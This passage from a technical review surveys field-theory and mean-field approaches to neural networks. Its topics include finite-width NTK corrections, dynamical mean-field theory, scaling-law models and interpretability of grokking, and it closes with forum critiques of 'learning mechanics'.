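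Guillen and colleagues used the rules to derive the first correction to the average NTK as a sum of five diagrams. They tested it on fully connected networks with GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU, by sampling 100,000 random networks at each width and measuring the kernel between two inputs at the fourth layer. The corrected theory matched the samples at widths of about 20 and above.

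They also proved that if the infinite-width network is at the edge of chaos, none of the cumulants that involve the NTK grows or shrinks exponentially with depth. In ReLU networks of width 200 and up to 30 layers, the average NTK grew linearly at the critical weight variance of 2 and exponentially above it.

If a network uses ReLU or another activation function that satisfies φ(ch) = cφ(h) for positive c, its average NTK for a single input has no finite-width corrections. A test on five million random four-layer ReLU networks confirmed this and showed that corrections appear when the NTK's two inputs differ.

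This theorem applies to the average over networks, and individual networks can be far from that average. In the small linear network, the average of Θ is 2 at every width, but its standard deviation is 2/√N. At N = 100, the initial kernel therefore varies by about 10 per cent between networks, while training changes each network's kernel by only 0.5 per cent.

All of these experiments sampled untrained networks. The diagrams provide the starting data for a theory of training to order 1/N, but the experiments do not show how well that theory predicts a trained network.

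Bordelon and Pehlevan note that first-order corrections work when feature learning is weak but can be wrong when it is strong. In the table above, the first-order formula is 6 per cent too high at γ₀ = 1 and 74 per cent too high at γ₀ = 3. Adding the next term, −γ₀⁴/4, changes the value at γ₀ = 3 to −9.25, which is impossible because Θ(x,x) is a sum of squares. The series diverges for γ₀ > 1, although the exact kernel remains finite.

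A commenter on the forum post *the paper that killed deep learning theory* argues that corrections to the NTK keep most of its poor generalisation to new data because they expand around a trivial theory. The commenter prefers to start from mean-field theories, in which features already change at leading order.

### A field theory of the whole training run

Bordelon and Pehlevan's dynamical mean-field theory provides such a starting point. It applies the saddle-point method used for random recurrent networks to the whole course of training.

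The auxiliary fields are averages over the neurons of a layer. One of them compares activations for two inputs at two training times:

Φ_ℓ(x,t; x′,s) = (1/N) Σ_i φ(h^i_ℓ(x,t)) φ(h^i_ℓ(x′,s)).

A second kernel, G_ℓ, does the same for the backpropagated gradients. The NTK is the sum over layers of G_{ℓ+1}Φ_ℓ. The kernels depend on two times, as in a recurrent network, because the initial weight matrix affects every later step.

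At the saddle point, each neuron of a layer is an independent draw from one distribution. Its pre-activation is

h(t) = u(t) + γ₀ × (accumulated effect of training up to time t),

where u is Gaussian with covariance Φ_{ℓ−1}. The second term depends on the past errors, the kernel of the layer below and the neuron's own backward signal. It also contains a correction that arises because the forward and backward passes use the same weights. At γ₀ = 0 only u remains, which is the lazy limit. For larger γ₀ and a nonlinear φ, the pre-activations are no longer Gaussian, even though the network is infinitely wide. The usual association of infinite width with a free theory therefore depends on the scaling.

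The equations are self-consistent because the kernels determine how the neurons behave and are themselves determined by averages over the neurons. To solve them numerically, Bordelon and Pehlevan guess the kernels, sample many neurons, recompute the kernels and repeat. They compared the solution with trained networks of several widths and depths, and with three simpler approximations: a fixed NTK, first-order corrections, and the assumption that forward and backward weights are independent. Schoenholz and colleagues relied on this last assumption for their gradient calculation. Each approximation failed in some regime where the full theory was accurate.

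They also trained convolutional networks on CIFAR images. Networks of different widths but equal γ₀ had similar losses and kernels throughout training. This supports γ₀ as the right quantity to hold fixed, but it is a weaker test than comparing the networks with a solution of the equations.

Solving the theory is computationally demanding because a kernel for P examples and T time steps has (PT)² entries. With 1,000 examples and 100 steps, each kernel in each layer has 10¹⁰ entries. The derivation also keeps P and the training time fixed while N goes to infinity. Large language models train on far more examples than their layers have neurons, so this order of limits may not suit them.

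### Models of scaling laws

The order of limits also matters for scaling laws, which describe how a model's test loss falls as a power law in model size, dataset size and compute. An infinitely wide network can fit a fixed dataset perfectly, and its loss can't vary with model size because its width is already infinite. Simon and colleagues therefore expect that a theory of scaling laws will need limits in which data and parameters grow together.

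Guillen and colleagues list two models of scaling laws in the field-theory literature, one by Alexander Maloney, Dan Roberts and James Sully (2022) and one by Zhengkang Zhang (2025). Both use Feynman diagrams, and Zhang uses a large-N expansion.

A much simpler calculation shows how a power law can arise. Suppose that the function to learn is a sum of independent components, and that component i contributes i^{−(1+α)} to the squared error as long as the model has not learned it. If a model of size N learns the N strongest components, the remaining error is

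Σ_{i>N} i^{−(1+α)} ≈ N^{−α}/α.

With α = 0.1, a model ten times larger has 21 per cent less error. But the exponent α comes directly from the assumed structure of the data. Simon and colleagues list such power laws in the task as one of several possible explanations, along with the dimension of the data and the way networks pack many features into few neurons. The architecture and the training algorithm may also play a part. They conclude that nobody yet knows what sets the exponents.

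### Weights as fields, and a second lattice dimension

The proposals so far treat outputs, neurons or kernels as the field. *Synaptic Field Theory for Neural Networks* (Lee, Lee and Yi, 2025) uses the weights instead. Training time becomes the theory's time, the we
 labels become positions in space, and the training data act as external sources.

Gradient flow contains only a first derivative in time, so it does not follow from an ordinary action. Lee and colleagues treat it as motion under strong friction and add an acceleration term:

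d²W/dt² + (1/η) dW/dt + ∂C/∂W = 0,

where C is the cost and η the step size. This equation does follow from an action, one with an overall factor e^{t/η}. The same factor appears for fields in a universe that expands at a constant rate, a parallel that Sven Krippendorf and Michael Spannowsky had noticed earlier.

Their worked example is a single linear layer in which each output connects to two neighbouring inputs. They write its cost as a sum over neighbouring weights,

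Σ_i [½K_i(W_{i+1} − W_i)² + ½J_iW_i²] + constant,

and replace W_i by a smooth field w(x). This last step has a problem. In the example, every weight feeds exactly one output, and every output depends on exactly two weights. The cost therefore contains products such as W_2W_3 and W_4W_5 but never W_3W_4. Every second K_i is zero, and the chain breaks up into separate pairs. In a continuous theory with a smooth K(x), a disturbance could spread along x, but in this network it can't leave its pair.

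For ordinary networks, Lee and colleagues obtain terms that connect weights at arbitrary distances. Distance has little meaning in these networks, because one can freely reorder the neurons in a hidden layer. The paper contains no experiments, and its suggestion that specially designed networks could have local actions is untested.

Jefferson and Ramakrishnan propose a different extension, in which training time would add a second dimension to their lattice. They expect stochastic gradient descent to supply a kinetic term for the weights, but have not yet published an action for this theory.

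In a rough sketch of such a gauge theory, the simplest link in the time direction is the identity matrix, because a neuron keeps its identity from one training step to the next. A plaquette then compares W_ℓ before and after a step, and the counterpart of the field strength is the update ΔW_ℓ. The sum of the squared entries of ΔW_ℓ does not change when neurons are relabelled, so it could serve as a kinetic term. However, the friction problem that Lee and colleagues faced would return. Bordelon and Pehlevan's kernels are already defined for every layer and training time, and a gauge theory would have to predict something that they do not.

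### A source of models for interpretability

Interpretability research tries to find out how a trained network arrives at its outputs. *Mean field sequence*, a series of forum posts by Dmitry and Lauren, argues that this research should make more use of mean-field theory. They say that any explanation of a mechanism compares the real network with an idealised one that people understand, so researchers need a stock of idealised models, which theory can supply.

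Their main example is modular addition, in which a network learns to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number. A network that sees only part of the addition table may first memorise that part and later switch abruptly to a rule that works for the rest. This is called grokking. Neel Nanda and colleagues inspected such networks and found that they use trigonometric functions. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel later derived these functions for a network with two layers of weights by calculating the statistical distribution of the trained weights. Their theory also predicts what fraction of the table the network must see before it switches. In the NTK regime, by contrast, known methods only memorise the examples they see.

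That derivation uses Bayesian learning, which samples networks according to how well they fit the data and how probable their weights were before seeing the data. Ordinary training follows gradients, and Nanda's networks also used a different loss function. Dmitry and Lauren answer that Bayesian and gradient-based experiments often find similar structures, and they point to dynamical mean-field theory for gradient-based training.

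Dmitry and Lauren also ran their own experiment, in which they trained a wide two-layer network with two inputs on a target function, and its neurons formed a clover-shaped cloud. They then trained 2,048 new neurons, each responding to the finished network's output without interacting with the others. Together the new neurons formed the same clover and had a very similar loss. When the output came from a network closer to the Gaussian process regime, the new neurons did not match that network. The self-consistency central to mean-field theory therefore held in the first network, but the second test shows that it does not hold automatically.

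Dmitry and Lauren say that the method works best for shallow networks or shallow mechanisms within deep ones. They hope that more complicated networks can be handled with renormalisation, which in physics extends mean-field ideas to systems whose local interactions matter. Existing applications of renormalisation to networks deal with the resolution of the inputs or the flow through random layers, and neither kind identifies a mechanism that a network has learned.

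### From small networks to transformers

Most of this evidence comes from networks much simpler than transformers.

| Result | Where it has support |
|---|---|
| Finite-width NTK (Guillen and colleagues) | random fully connected networks |
| Dynamical mean-field theory (Bordelon and Pehlevan) | fully connected and small convolutional networks |
| Self-consistent neurons (Dmitry and Lauren) | two-layer networks |
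| Weights as fields (Lee and colleagues) | one toy example on paper |
| Training as a second dimension (Jefferson and Ramakrishnan) | a proposal |
| Lazy training during fine-tuning (Simon and colleagues) | language models |
| Two different limits of infinite depth (Simon and colleagues) | transformers |

Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence suggesting that language models stay close to the lazy regime during fine-tuning, a short second round of training that adapts a finished model to a new task. If so, the NTK may describe fine-tuning in transformers, even though it fails for the first, much longer stage of training.

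The last row concerns residual networks. If each of L layers adds a contribution scaled by 1/L, the signal changes smoothly with depth in the limit of many layers. If the contributions are scaled by 1/√L, the signal moves like a random walk. Transformers trained with these two scalings reach qualitatively different solutions, and theorists do not yet know which limit is more relevant.

Simon and colleagues take results like these as signs of an emerging "learning mechanics", a theory of training that predicts aggregate quantities such as the loss. The forum post *Quick Paper Review* disputes how useful the field has been, arguing that it has mostly explained known observations after the fact, with μP as the notable exception. Even μP's rules can be found by experiment or from simple toy models, as the learning-rate example above illustrates. The reviewer had also heard from deep learning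 engineers that academic theories of this kind had not helped them with large language models.

A second objection in the review, which matters more for interpretability, is that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithm that a particular network has learned, or of auditing that network. This difficulty applies directly to field theories because they describe ensembles. For instance, the theory of modular addition predicts how the weights are distributed over many trained networks, but an auditor has only one network to examine.

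A commenter on the review argued that the theory's failure to connect with the largest models is informative. The commenter reasoned that if a sophisticated account of the learning process explains so little about these models, much of the complexity may lie in the data. The reviewer replied that researchers already knew by 2016 that a theory of generalisation must refer to the data, because the same networks can fit random labels.

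*Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* took back part of the reviewer's criticism within days. The reviewer had learned that μP grew out of the earlier work on signals in random networks, and so came from a cumulative research tradition instead of one person's insight. The reviewer still saw no established theory of why gradient descent generalises or which features a network learns, and agreed with a reader that μP alone has little relevance to AI safety.
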